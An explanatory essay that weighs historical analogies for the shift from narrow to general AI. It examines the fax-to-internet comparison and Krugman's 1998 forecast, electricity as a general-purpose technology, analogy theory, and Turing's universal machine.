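# Historical analogies for the step from narrow to general AI: the fax machine and the internet, electricity, the industrial revolution and others

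## What an analogy between AI and an older technology claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that takes thought when people do it. For most of the field's history, an AI program did one job, such as playing chess. The largest AI companies now want to build a single system that can do nearly all the mental work people do. People often explain how big that change is by comparing it to an older one. Some compare it to the gap between the fax machine and the internet, and others call AI the new electricity.

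Analogies between AI and older technologies are memorable but vague, so two people can accept the same one and still disagree about what will happen and when. Readers have to work out what an analogy claims before they can check it against history.

### Narrow and general AI

Engineers build or train a narrow AI system for one task or a small family of tasks. Baum and Villasenor (2023), in *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?*, give the example of a chess program that plays superbly but can't write an essay on the causes of the First World War. Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that anyone can predict that a top chess program will only play chess, even though nobody can foresee its every move. Engineers have to retrain a narrow system to give it a new skill.

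General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that can do most of the mental tasks people can do. The nearest examples are the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of their training consists of predicting text, and doing this well draws on so many skills that one model can write code, analyse a photograph and reason through a problem without separate training for each.

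Whether these models already count as general AI depends on the definition. METR's *AGI*, an overview from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists several. One from 1997, from a discussion of international security, requires AI that can be used wherever industry or the military would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI in 2023. Other definitions use only economic thresholds, such as $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10%. The related term "transformative AI" is also defined by effects, and means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead measures systems against human cognition and sets economic value aside.

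The same system can therefore be AGI under one definition and fall short under another, a problem that *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines at length. When researchers announced in 2023 that they had seen "sparks" of general intelligence in an early model, supporters and critics of the claim largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differing definitions. Analogies for the step from narrow to general AI have the same problem, because the size of the step depends on the definition. A chess program is probably much closer to a system that earns $100 billion than to what Aguirre calls "full" AGI, which would match or beat top experts at essentially every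 mental task.

Breadth is also distinct from level of ability. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Anyone who uses the term this way will mistake a comparison about breadth for one about power.

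By late 2026, AI has partly made the step from narrow to general. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said in September that AGI had arrived, though neither defined it, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes. The model that prompted their claims, GPT-6 Astra, works across mathematics, software, science and office tasks. Anthropic's general model Claude Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specially for robots on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six leading models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged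 AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI because it performs like an expert in many tasks but falls well behind people in important parts of the work.

### How an analogy works

Every analogy explains an unfamiliar thing, the target, by comparing it to a familiar one, the source. In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) asked how a hearer uses the source to understand the target. A battery can be compared to a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. It doesn't matter that they differ in size, colour and substance, and finding that both tend to be cylindrical would not improve the analogy.

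Gentner made the point exact by separating attributes from relations. An attribute describes one object, as in YELLOW(sun). A relation joins two or more, as in REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun). The hearer pairs each object b in the source with an object t in the target and then follows a few rules:

- Drop the attributes. That A(b) is true gives no reason to expect A(t).
- Try to keep the relations, so that R(b₁, b₂) in the source suggests R(t₁, t₂) in the target.
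- Where there are many relations to choose from, prefer those that belong to a connected system, held together by higher-order relations such as "causes".

Gentner calls the preference for connected systems the systematicity principle. In the comparison of the atom to the solar system, for example, the sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but people apply only the difference in mass to the nucleus and the electron. Mass is tied to the other facts about the system, since a planet heavier than the sun would have the sun circling it, while heat does not affect the orbits. Some experimental evidence supports this account. When Gentner asked people to interpret comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb", they wrote mostly about relations, and they rated comparisons as most apt when their interpretations included the most relations.

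People who compare AI to electricity usually mean that both follow the same chain of causes, in which a cheap and versatile input appears, firms redesign their work around it, and output rises. It doesn't matter to this comparison that electricity is a physical current and AI is software. A critic has to show that some part of the causal chain doesn't hold.

A well-connected analogy can still mislead about the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of arguing that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Present-day Mars is frozen, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold hinders life, so the ancient planet was probably more hospitable, and the closer match supports the weaker conclusion. Structure-mapping is a good account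 of what people understand by an analogy, but Gentner treated whether to accept the result as a separate question.

### Single comparisons and four-part analogies

The analogy "AI is like electricity" has one source, electricity, and one target, AI. It suggests that something similar to what happened with electricity will happen with AI.

"The fax machine is to the internet as narrow AI is to general AI" has a different form. It is a four-part analogy, which compares two relationships. Gentner's arithmetical example is 3:6::2:4, which works because 6 is twice 3 and 4 is twice 2. The analogy 3:6::200:400 is just as good, although 3 is much less like 200 than like 2, because the similarity between the numbers themselves doesn't matter. Gentner finds the same form in A. E. Housman's remark that he could no more define poetry than a terrier can define a rat. The remark compares how a poet relates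 to poetry with how a terrier relates to a rat, and doesn't imply that poets are otherwise like terriers.

Someone who uses the fax analogy likewise makes no direct claim about either machine, such as that a chess program resembles a fax machine or that general AI will be a network that connects people. It would therefore be a mistake to defend or attack the analogy by listing ways in which AI is or isn't like the internet.

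The pairs 3:6 and 200:400 have the same ratio, but the difference is 3 in the first and 200 in the second. Similarly, someone who accepts that general AI is to narrow AI as the internet was to the fax machine still doesn't know how much general AI will change, unless they also know how much narrow AI has already changed.

The other limit is that an analogy may not show which relation the speaker means. The pair 3:6 fits both "twice as great" and "three more". A second pair, 2:4, would show that doubling is meant, whereas 2:5 would show that the relation is "three more". This works because everyone knows the numbers. With AI, the last term is what the hearer is trying to learn about, so it cannot show which relation is meant. The internet handled more kinds of communication than the fax machine, had larger effects on the economy, and worked on different technical principles. The analogy alone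 does not show which of these differences is supposed to hold between narrow and general AI.

### Scope, size, speed and kind

Most of the ambiguity goes away if one asks whether the speaker is making a claim about the scope, size, speed or kind of change. Scope is how many tasks or industries the change reaches, and size is how large its effects are where it reaches. Speed is how fast those effects come, which depends on both invention and diffusion (the spread of a technology into actual use). Kind is whether the new thing is the same sort of thing as the old one or calls for different ideas altogether.

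The four don't always occur together. A technology may be used in every office and change little in any of them, or transform a single industry within five years and leave the others unchanged. A difference in kind is perhaps the hardest to establish, since people can agree on every measurable effect and still disagree about whether a machine that plans its own work is a tool.

A good test case is the phrase "AI is the new electricity", which Knowledge at Wharton reported from a conference speech by Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded Google's Brain project. In a talk at Stanford, Ng said that electricity had transformed almost everything a century earlier, and that he could hardly think of an industry that AI would not transform "in the next several years" (Lynch, 2017).

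Ng claims that AI will reach nearly every industry, and electricity is a sensible analogy for that scope. He also claims that this will happen within "several years", a timescale he added rather than took from the history of electricity. Electricity is an awkward analogy for that speed, because factories took decades to reorganise around electric power. If AI does reach every industry, but only by the 2050s, Ng will have been right about scope and wrong about speed, while the history of electricity will have been a fair guide to both.

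Ng made no dramatic claim about what kind of technology AI was. In the same talk, Ng called AI "extremely limited" next to human intelligence and likened worry about evil robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars. The AI of 2017 was mostly narrow, and Ng's examples included web search and loan approval. So the best-known comparison between AI and an older technology was not originally about the step from narrow to general AI, though people now use it for that purpose.

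### General-purpose technology and general intelligence

The word "general" makes this mistake easy because it has two meanings. In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" for inventions, such as the steam engine and electricity, that spread across most of the economy, keep improving, and prompt further inventions. "General" here describes how widely people use a technology and what they build on it, whereas in "general intelligence" it describes what the system itself can do. Joining Dots' *Artificial general-purpose intelligence* draws this contrast by observing that people asked what electricity could power, and nobody asked whether it was intelligent.

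A general-purpose technology can exist without general intelligence, and vice versa. Electricity is a general-purpose technology with no intelligence. A set of narrow AI systems, one for each trade, could also spread across the economy and prompt new inventions. A company could also build a system that matched people at every mental task but keep it in a laboratory, where it would have almost no users. Evidence for one is therefore weak evidence for the other. Joining Dots recalls the screenshots of chatbots miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry", which many people took as proof that the technology was a failure. Such an error counts against a claim of human-like intelligence, but it has little bearing on how many industries will find the same chatbot useful.

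Joining Dots also holds that European law already follows the economists, because the EU's AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" by the wide range of distinct tasks it can perform competently. That seems only half right. The Act's definition doesn't depend on human-like thought, but it still depends on what a model can do, so a model could meet it before any firm had adopted it.

The electricity analogy could prove correct in every detail even if general AI never arrives. If general AI does arrive, the analogy gives some idea of how a useful input spreads, but very little of what happens when that input can do the work of the people who would have redesigned factories to use it.

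### Why people use history, and what one case can support

No society has yet had fully general AI, so analogy may be the only evidence available about how societies respond to it. Archaeologists face a similar problem with ancient peoples they cannot question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how they interpreted odd marks on the necks of ancient Moche pots from Peru by analogy with potters there today, who use such marks to tell their own work apart in a shared kiln. More modestly, an analogy can also persuade people that an idea is worth investigating, which is roughly how Darwin used the breeding of domestic animals to introduce natural selection.

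However, people are more likely to draw on an analogy when the two situations look alike on the surface. In her 2025 entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Gentner describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which participants had to make a persuasive case about a situation that paralleled the plot of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of them drew on it. When only the underlying relations matched, 30% did. The internet may come to mind for AI partly because both involve computers, whether or not its history is the most instructive.

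A single case proves little, even if it is well chosen. Aristotle analysed an argument that the Athenians should not fight their neighbours the Thebans, because the Thebans' war against their own neighbours, the Phocians, had turned out badly. The argument infers a rule about all wars between neighbours from one war, then applies that rule to the new war. Applying the rule is sound, but the rule itself rests on a single example. "The internet changed far more than the fax machine, so general AI will change far more than narrow AI" has the same structure, and relies on an unstated rule about what happens whenever a general technology follows a specialised one.

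Adding more similarities does not fix this. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that some rotate and that several have moons, and concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to suppose they had inhabitants. The similarities were real but had little to do with what makes life possible. Philosophers have never found an acceptable general rule for telling good analogical inferences from bad ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it doubtful that a simple one exists, because relevance depends on the subject.

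The philosopher Paul Bartha instead offers a procedure that suits the history of technology well. The first step is to identify what connected the known features of the source to the outcome. The second is to ask whether the same connection could hold in the target, or whether some critical difference rules it out. If electricity spread slowly because owners had to rebuild their factories, the question for AI is whether firms must rebuild anything comparable before they can benefit. The history of electricity raises this question, but answering it requires facts about AI and the firms that use it.

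## The fax machine and the internet

Bartha's first step, finding what connected the source's features to its outcome, is fairly easy here. People found far more uses for the internet than for the fax machine, mainly because the two were designed differently, and the design determined what people could send.

### What each one can carry

A fax machine copies a sheet of paper over a telephone call. Its scanner reads the page as rows of dots and records each dot as black or white. Each row has 1,728 dots, and a page has roughly 1,100 rows at the standard setting. Most of a typical page is blank, so the machine saves time by sending the lengths of the white and black runs instead of every dot. A modem turns those lengths into tones, and the receiving machine turns the tones back into dots and prints them.

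Every step of faxing is designed for a sheet of paper. To send music by fax, engineers would have to change the sending and receiving machines and the international standard they follow.

The internet carries packets instead. The sending computer cuts any kind of data into small pieces and labels each piece with the receiver's address. Computers called routers read the address and pass the packet on towards its destination. They handle it the same way whether it holds part of a letter or part of a song. The receiving computer puts the pieces back in order, and a program there determines how the data is used.

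Anyone can add a new use by writing a program for the computers at the ends, without the network's operators changing anything. Tim Berners-Lee added the World Wide Web in this way around 1990, and other people later added telephone calls and films. Operators did have to build faster links before films worked well, but they didn't have to redesign the packet. The wires explain little of the difference between the fax machine and the internet, because in 1998 most households that used the internet reached it over an ordinary telephone line, as a fax machine does. Much of the internet's versatility came from the computers at each end, which can run any program.

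The analogy works best as a claim about scope. Someone who studied fax machines in 1985 could have predicted faster, cheaper and colour faxes, but probably not search engines or online auctions. Similarly, nobody could predict from a complete account of a chess program what people will do with a system that accepts any task they can describe in words. General models also resemble the packet network in that a user can try a new task by typing a request, without anyone rebuilding the model.

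People could foresee some of the internet's uses, though, by studying computers. In 1967 the futurist Herman Kahn predicted in *The Year 2000* that most people would have home computers and use them to search databases and communicate. In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (1998), the economist Paul Krugman went back to Kahn's lists and couldn't think of an important technology since 1967 that was missing from them. The analogy therefore supports the claim that a specialised technology is a poor guide to what a general one will do, but not that the general one is unpredictable.

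The internet is also more evenly general than AI. A packet network carries every kind of data about equally well, while even the best general models are much better at some tasks than at others. A network that can send any data is almost fully general, but a model that accepts any request may still answer some of them badly.

### Krugman's prediction

Nobody seems to have recorded who first compared the step from narrow to general AI to the gap between the fax machine and the internet. People were comparing the two older technologies by 1998 at the latest, and the most famous comparison made the opposite point, that the gap between them was small.

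The fax machine comparison comes from the column in which Krugman discussed Kahn, published in June 1998 in *Red Herring*, a Silicon Valley magazine. Krugman's theme was that technology had disappointed people. Kahn had listed 100 innovations as "very likely" by 2000. By Krugman's count only about a third had arrived, mostly in information processing, and the missing ones included undersea cities and radical new sources of power. Krugman gave two reasons why the striking progress of computers had not made up for this. The power of computers had grown much faster than their usefulness; word processing, for example, had hardly improved since the late 1980s. And information technology employed no more than 3 or 4% of American workers.

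Krugman wrote that the growth of the internet would "slow drastically", because "most people have nothing to say to each other". He expected people to see by 2005 or so that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. He also expected American productivity to drop sharply in 1998, inflation to return, and the number of jobs for computer specialists eventually to fall. David Henderson, who wrote the magazine's economics column in those years, pointed out on Econlib (2010) that productivity growth did not fall and inflation did not go above 4%.

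Krugman has changed his account of the prediction. When people used it against his views on Bitcoin in 2013, he told Business Insider that it came from a playful piece for the *New York Times Magazine*, written as if by someone looking back from 2098 (*Paul Krugman Responds To All The People*). The fact-checking site Snopes found that the *Times* piece dated from 1996 and didn't contain the passage. Krugman then said that he must have written the *Red Herring* column quickly while he was busy with the Asian financial crisis, and that he "got it wrong". The *Official Paul Krugman Web Page*, from his years at MIT, lists a June 1998 *Red Herring* piece titled "Future imperfect". The prediction was therefore a real forecast for a specific date, though a hasty one.

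### Metcalfe's law

Krugman based his forecast on a flaw in Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb about the value of networks. Bob Metcalfe was a pioneer of Ethernet, a system for linking nearby computers. In *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networking*, he recalls a slide from about 1980 that he used to sell Ethernet by persuading early customers to build networks above a "critical mass". The writer George Gilder named the law after him in 1993.

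In a network of n users, each can link to n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every link twice, so the number of possible links is n(n − 1)/2. Ten users have 45 possible links, and 100 users have 4,950, or 110 times as many. If every link is worth the same, the value of the network grows roughly as the square of its size. The cost of connecting users grows only in proportion to their number, so past a certain size the network is worth more than it costs.

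Krugman objected that most of those links are worth nothing, because most pairs of people will never want to talk. *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law* (2005), by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly, makes a similar objection more carefully. It argues that the rule greatly overestimates a network's value, and that n log n is a better estimate than n².

One way to get n log n is to rank each member's contacts by how much they matter. Suppose the second contact is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The network is then worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1) to each member, a sum that grows like the logarithm of n. Multiplying by the n members gives n log n.

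| Members | Possible links | Value to each member under the ranking rule | Value of the whole network under the ranking rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 2.8 | 28 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 5.2 | 518 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 7.5 | 7,484 |

Each tenfold growth in membership now adds only about 2.3 to what a member gets, whereas Metcalfe's law would multiply it by ten. The two rules also imply different gains from mergers. The Kurzweil Library's *Researchers: Metcalfe's Law overshoots the mark* (2005) gives the example of two networks with 1,048,576 members each. That number is 2 to the 20th power, so its base-2 logarithm is 20, and doubling the number raises the logarithm to 21. Joining the networks therefore raises the value of each membership by 5%, from 20 to 21, while under Metcalfe's law it doubles their total value.

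The dispute had practical importance because investors had used Metcalfe's law to justify paying high prices for unprofitable internet companies. According to Converge Digest (2006), Odlyzko, Tilly and Bob Briscoe later argued in *IEEE Spectrum* that the difference between n² and n log n explained much of the gap between dot-com prices and real value. *Metcalfe's Law*, an essay on Gwern.net, calls the critics' arguments poor and holds that companies such as Facebook and the Chinese firm Tencent became more valuable with size in much the way Metcalfe guessed. That evidence seems suggestive at best, because a growing company usually also gets better at selling advertisements, which would make its value rise faster than its membership under either rule.

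Krugman's forecast could have been wrong even if he was right about the flaw. Even under n log n, each newcomer makes the network slightly more valuable to everyone already on it. A person will also pay for a connection to reach a few friends and an employer, even if they never use most of the other links. Counting pairs of people who might talk also leaves out shopping, reading and looking things up, which many people went online to do.

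Another weakness of Metcalfe's law for comparing these two technologies is that it applies equally to both. A hundred fax machines have 4,950 possible links, as many as a hundred computers. The internet differed in what could pass along those links, which the law doesn't measure. Dror Poleg, in *Krugman is wrong about the internet. Again*, calls Krugman's prediction ridiculous but the analogy behind it brilliant, because the fax machine had also made it easier to share written material. Email was among the main uses of the internet in 1998, so it wasn't silly to see the internet as a better fax machine.

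### How wrong the prediction was

People were arguing about the comparison well before 2005. On 5 May 2000 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, quoted Krugman's forecasts to a mailing list where the economist Robin Hanson had recommended Krugman's work. Bostrom (2000), in *RE: Krugman critiques Dow 36K*, found the fax comparison extraordinary. He wrote that the stock market surely valued Cisco, which makes routers, more highly than the entire fax machine industry, and asked, "What am I missing?"

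Hanson (2000) replied within half an hour, under the same heading. He had also winced at Krugman's line, which he took as hyperbole. But he suggested that, on a logarithmic scale, the internet's true effect might be closer to the fax machine's than to the estimates of many of the people Krugman was arguing against. He conceded that "being less wrong doesn't make [Krugman] right."

A logarithmic scale measures error by ratios. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the internet turned out to matter ten times as much as the fax machine, and that enthusiasts had forecast a thousand times as much. Krugman would have been off by a factor of 10 and the enthusiasts by a factor of 100. Some forecasts of the period were very high. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* cites the economist Rudi Dornbusch, who predicted an endless boom in 1998, and Scott McNealy, the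 head of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, who believed the internet had changed the nature of the business cycle.

Bostrom's test is less decisive than it looks. A company's market value reflects what investors expect it to earn, and Cisco's shares lost most of their value over the next two years. Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner, who wrote *Freakonomics*, made a similar argument in 2014 with more solid companies. Snopes quotes them as saying that Google, Amazon and Facebook were together worth more than $700 billion, which exceeded the gross domestic product (GDP) of all but eighteen countries. But GDP measures what a country produces in one year, whereas market value reflects expected profits over many years. Some of those profits also came from business that bookshops and newspapers lost. Market values show that the internet made some companies very rich, but its effect on the whole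 economy has to be measured by output.

### The internet in the productivity figures

In March 2023 Krugman wrote in the *New York Times* that large language models were unlikely to affect the economy much in the near future, as Fortune (2023) reported. Several readers responded by quoting the fax prediction at him. In a column a few days later, Krugman admitted that he had obviously been wrong about the internet "petering out", but concluded that by the numbers the sceptics had won "hands down" on its economic effect.

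Krugman used official American estimates of labour productivity and total factor productivity going back to 1948. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity is output for a given amount of labour and capital combined, and economists use its growth as a rough measure of technological progress. Krugman argued that a fundamental innovation should raise the growth of both for a long time, especially total factor productivity. He looked at growth over 25-year periods, partly because that is about a generation and partly because he had made his bad prediction 25 years before, and found no great boom after the rise of the internet. Growth over ten-year periods did show a bump between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, but he judged it modest and short.

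Krugman also cited the economist Robert Gordon, whose 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* argues that the inventions of recent decades were much less fundamental than those of 1870 to 1940. Gordon's estimates of total factor productivity growth in the United States are:

- about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970
- about 0.6% a year from 1970 to 1994
- about 1.0% a year from 1994 to 2004
- about 0.4% a year from 2004 to 2014

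If productivity grows 1.9% a year for fifty years, the same labour and capital produce about two and a half times as much by the end. In the internet's best decade, productivity grew 1.0% a year instead of 0.6%, which left output only about 4% higher than it would have been.

But 4% of an economy that produces over $25 trillion a year is about a trillion dollars a year. Computers, better management and other things must have caused part of the bump. Still, if the internet caused a reasonable share of it, it is hard to believe that fax machines ever did as much, even though the same figures make the internet look small next to electric motors and indoor plumbing.

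Krugman's column doesn't really address this, because it switches comparisons. In 1998 he compared the internet to the fax machine, but in 2023 he compared it to the washing machine. About one in five American households had a washing machine around 1920, and nearly all had one, or could use one, by 1970. Krugman asks whether anyone is sure that broadband made more difference. It is a good question, but someone who isn't sure could still think the fax prediction was badly wrong.

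BloombergQuint makes the same mistake when it says that the data support Krugman's fax machine comparison. It quotes Skanda Amarnath, of the research group Employ America, who observes that productivity growth was weaker in the internet age and that much online business merely replaced shops and older media. Those are fair points against the people who forecast a boom, but productivity statistics cover the whole economy. They can't isolate the contribution of the internet or the fax machine, which means they can't be used to compare the two. Krugman mentions that something else, such as the mysterious decline of productivity in construction, may have cancelled out the internet's gains, though he calls this explanation an excuse.

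A second internet boom is possible, but the history of the internet alone gives little reason to expect one. Electricity took decades to increase factory output noticeably, which shows that a slow start doesn't rule out large gains later. But the internet's faster growth came first, and the slowdown followed.

Another reply is that GDP counts what people pay for, so it largely misses free benefits such as the pleasure of watching a concert on YouTube, which is Krugman's own example. Henderson had made a related complaint about computers in 1997, in a column he later reprinted on Econlib. He wrote that cash machines had spared people a trip to the bank at lunchtime, and that professionals no longer needed a secretary to retype their memos. If the government's data didn't show such gains, Henderson argued, something might be wrong with the data.

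Krugman accepts that official figures understate progress but says that they always have. The figures didn't directly count the benefit of better sanitation, which saved many infants' lives, or of the much cleaner air after 1970. Undercounting would strengthen the case for the internet over earlier technologies only if its uncounted benefits were larger than theirs, and he doubts that they are.

This answer seems strong when the internet is compared with the great inventions of the past, but it is much weaker when the comparison is with the fax machine. Firms bought fax machines and used them mainly for business, so most of the benefit probably showed up in measured output. Billions of people got search, maps and video for free on the internet. Leaving out free services therefore makes the gap between the two technologies look smaller than it was.

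Krugman has not been entirely consistent. In a 2014 interview, he said that he had "greatly underestimated the economic impact of IT" and had wrongly doubted that a productivity boom was coming in the mid-1990s. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the sceptics were right, unless the boom was real but brief. Krugman seems to think it was in a more recent essay on AI and the history of productivity, where he says the boom ended disappointingly early and asks whether the payoff lasted only ten years.

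### What carries over to AI

Bostrom and Krugman both knew about fax machines and the internet, yet they disagreed enormously about the gap between them. "Fax to internet" now means a huge difference only because everyone has seen what happened next. Nobody has seen what will happen with AI, so a speaker who compares general AI to the internet has already assumed that it will be a great success. Kahn's list is a useful corrective. About two-thirds of the innovations he thought very likely had not arrived by the time Krugman counted, and nobody uses those failed predictions, such as undersea cities, as analogies for general AI.

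Hindsight doesn't make the comparison false. A speaker can use the fax machine to help people picture how general models can take on a wide range of work, but the support for that claim comes from direct evidence about the models.

The fax machine also didn't develop into the internet. Alexander Bain patented an early version in 1843, before the telephone existed, and the internet grew out of separate research on linking computers in the 1960s. No series of improvements to the fax machine would have produced it. Narrow and general AI are more closely related. Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's large language models, in 2017 as a system for translation, a fairly narrow task. Others then found that larger versions trained on more text could do many other tasks. If the fax analogy is taken to mean that narrow and general AI are different kinds of technology,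 it suggests a sharper break between them than there has been.

Andy Mills, who created the podcast series *The Last Invention*, makes a related comparison that avoids this problem. He says in Digital Disruption's *How AI Will Save Humanity* that "the chat bot is to the AI what the website is to the internet". Mills is answering people who judge the technology by today's chatbots, and he argues that companies are not investing so much money just to get a better website. Chatbots run on an AI model as websites run on the internet, so his comparison describes how current AI products relate to the technology underneath them rather than a step from narrow to general AI.

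The most serious difference may be that the fax machine and the internet only carry messages, which people have to write, read and act on, while AI can act itself. A four-part analogy can still hold despite this difference, and even narrow AI acts, in that a chess program chooses moves. But the difference affects how large the gap between the narrow and the general technology can become. The value of a communications network depends on people who have the time and the wish to use it, which is why Krugman could argue that they would run out of things to say. A general AI that did the work itself would not face that limit. It could also do harm in a way that a network cannot, by making bad choices of its own.

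Krugman's other argument applies to AI with more force. He wrote in 2023 that most of what people consume is physical goods or services delivered in person, which the internet changed much less than it changed information. Similarly, an AI that could do any office job but couldn't lay bricks or wash a patient would change much of the economy far less than it changed office work. How much this matters depends on two questions that the internet's history can't settle: how soon AI can run capable robots, and how much of the cost of a house or a hospital stay is for planning and paperwork.

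How far the internet surpassed the fax machine depends on the measure. The internet is far ahead in use, since the fax machine did one job, mostly in offices. Its lead in daily life is probably even larger, because it changed how people shop, find partners and spend their evenings. Its lead in economic output is real but much harder to see. AI already shows the same split. Krugman (2026), in *Technology and Social Change*, writes that AI may have been adopted faster than any other major technology in history, while its effect on the economy remains unclear. So someone who says that general AI will be to narrow AI as the internet was to the fax machine could be forecasting that nearly everyone will use general AI every day, and that productivity will grow about half a percentage point faster for ten years.

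## Single-purpose machines and the general-purpose computer

Computing also moved from special-purpose to general-purpose machines. A calculating machine does one kind of sum, while a computer runs whatever program it is given. Unlike the fax analogy, this one starts from an exact result. In 1936, before anyone had built a modern computer, the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that a single machine could do the work of every other machine of a certain kind.

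### Turing's universal machine

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living. In his paper *On Computable Numbers*, Turing asked what such a person does with pencil and paper. They look at a symbol, keep track of where they are, write or erase a symbol, and move on to the next one. Turing described a machine that could do only these things.

A Turing machine works on a tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. It reads one square at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of internal states. A table of rules defines the machine completely. For each combination of state and symbol, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next.

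A machine that adds one to a binary number, for example, starts at the rightmost digit and needs a single working state and two rules.

- If the square holds 1, write 0, move one square left and apply the rules again.
- If the square holds 0 or is blank, write 1 and stop.

Given 1011, which is eleven, the machine changes the last two 1s to 0s, changes the 0 before them to 1, and stops. The tape then reads 1100, which is twelve. The same two rules work for a number of any length, but they only add one, so multiplication needs a different table and therefore a different machine.

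Turing then wrote the tables themselves in symbols. One of his rules was "in state 1, on a blank square, write symbol 1, move right and go to state 2". In his code this became DADDCRDAA, where DA is state 1, D is a blank, DC is symbol 1, R is right and DAA is state 2. A string of such rules describes a whole machine and can be written on a tape like any other data.

The universal machine is one whose own table tells it how to follow these descriptions. Its tape holds the description of some other machine, M, and a running record of M's tape, position and state. It then repeats three steps:

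1. Find M's current state, and the symbol M is looking at, in the record.
2. Search the description for the rule that covers that combination.
3. Change the record as the rule directs.

Each round reproduces one step of M. The universal machine's table never changes. It adds one when its tape holds the adding machine's description, and multiplies when the tape holds a multiplying machine's description.

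Turing's proof shows only that a universal machine can do whatever any other Turing machine can do, given enough time and tape. The claim that Turing machines can carry out any calculation a person could do by following rules is the Church–Turing thesis. Nobody can prove it, because "following rules" has no mathematical definition, but nobody has found a counterexample. Turing also showed in the same paper that some problems are beyond all Turing machines, including universal ones. For example, no Turing machine can determine, for every machine it might be given, whether that machine will ever print a particular symbol.

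### From rewiring to programs

Engineers had built single-purpose calculating machines long before Turing. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor of the 1870s used wheels and pulleys to add up the forces that move the tide in a harbour, and it was useless for anything else. A desk calculator was more flexible, but a clerk had to choose each operation and type in each number.

The ENIAC, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania completed in 1945, was partway between a single-purpose machine and a general-purpose computer. The US Army paid for it to calculate artillery tables, but its first large job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Operators set up each new problem by plugging in cables and turning switches, which could take days. The machine could then calculate the path of a shell in about half a minute.

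In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann described a successor to the ENIAC that would keep its instructions in the same memory as its numbers. Historians still argue about how much he owed to Turing. A small machine at the University of Manchester ran the first program of this kind in June 1948, taking 52 minutes to find the largest factor of 262,144 other than the number itself. The engineers could give it another task just by changing the instructions in its memory. In the same year, engineers altered the ENIAC to take coded instructions from banks of switches. It calculated more slowly afterwards, but operators could set up a new problem much faster.

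The ENIAC could have done most of what its successors did if someone had been willing to rewire it. Stored programs mainly made it easier to change tasks. This mattered a great deal because nobody would spend two days plugging in cables for a small task such as writing a letter.

### From separate AI systems to single models

AI has gone through similar stages. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used chips designed for chess. Google trained its 2016 translation system on sentences paired with their translations, and DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, its 2020 system for predicting the shapes of proteins, on proteins whose shapes were known. Each system needed its own team and data, and none could do another's task.

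By then, most of the field already shared a method. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* describes how deep learning has driven progress in nearly every area of AI since about 2012. In deep learning, an algorithm uses many examples to adjust a large set of numbers until the results improve. For several years, though, engineers still trained a separate model for each task.

Around 2018, researchers began to train one model on a large amount of text and then retrain it slightly for each use, much like rewiring the ENIAC. Users of OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, could often skip the retraining and describe the task in the text they gave the model.

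| | One task only | Reconfigured for each task | Task supplied as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating machines | Kelvin's tide predictor | The ENIAC in 1945 | Stored-program computers |
| AI | Deep Blue, AlphaFold 2 | Language models retrained for each use | GPT-3 and later general models |

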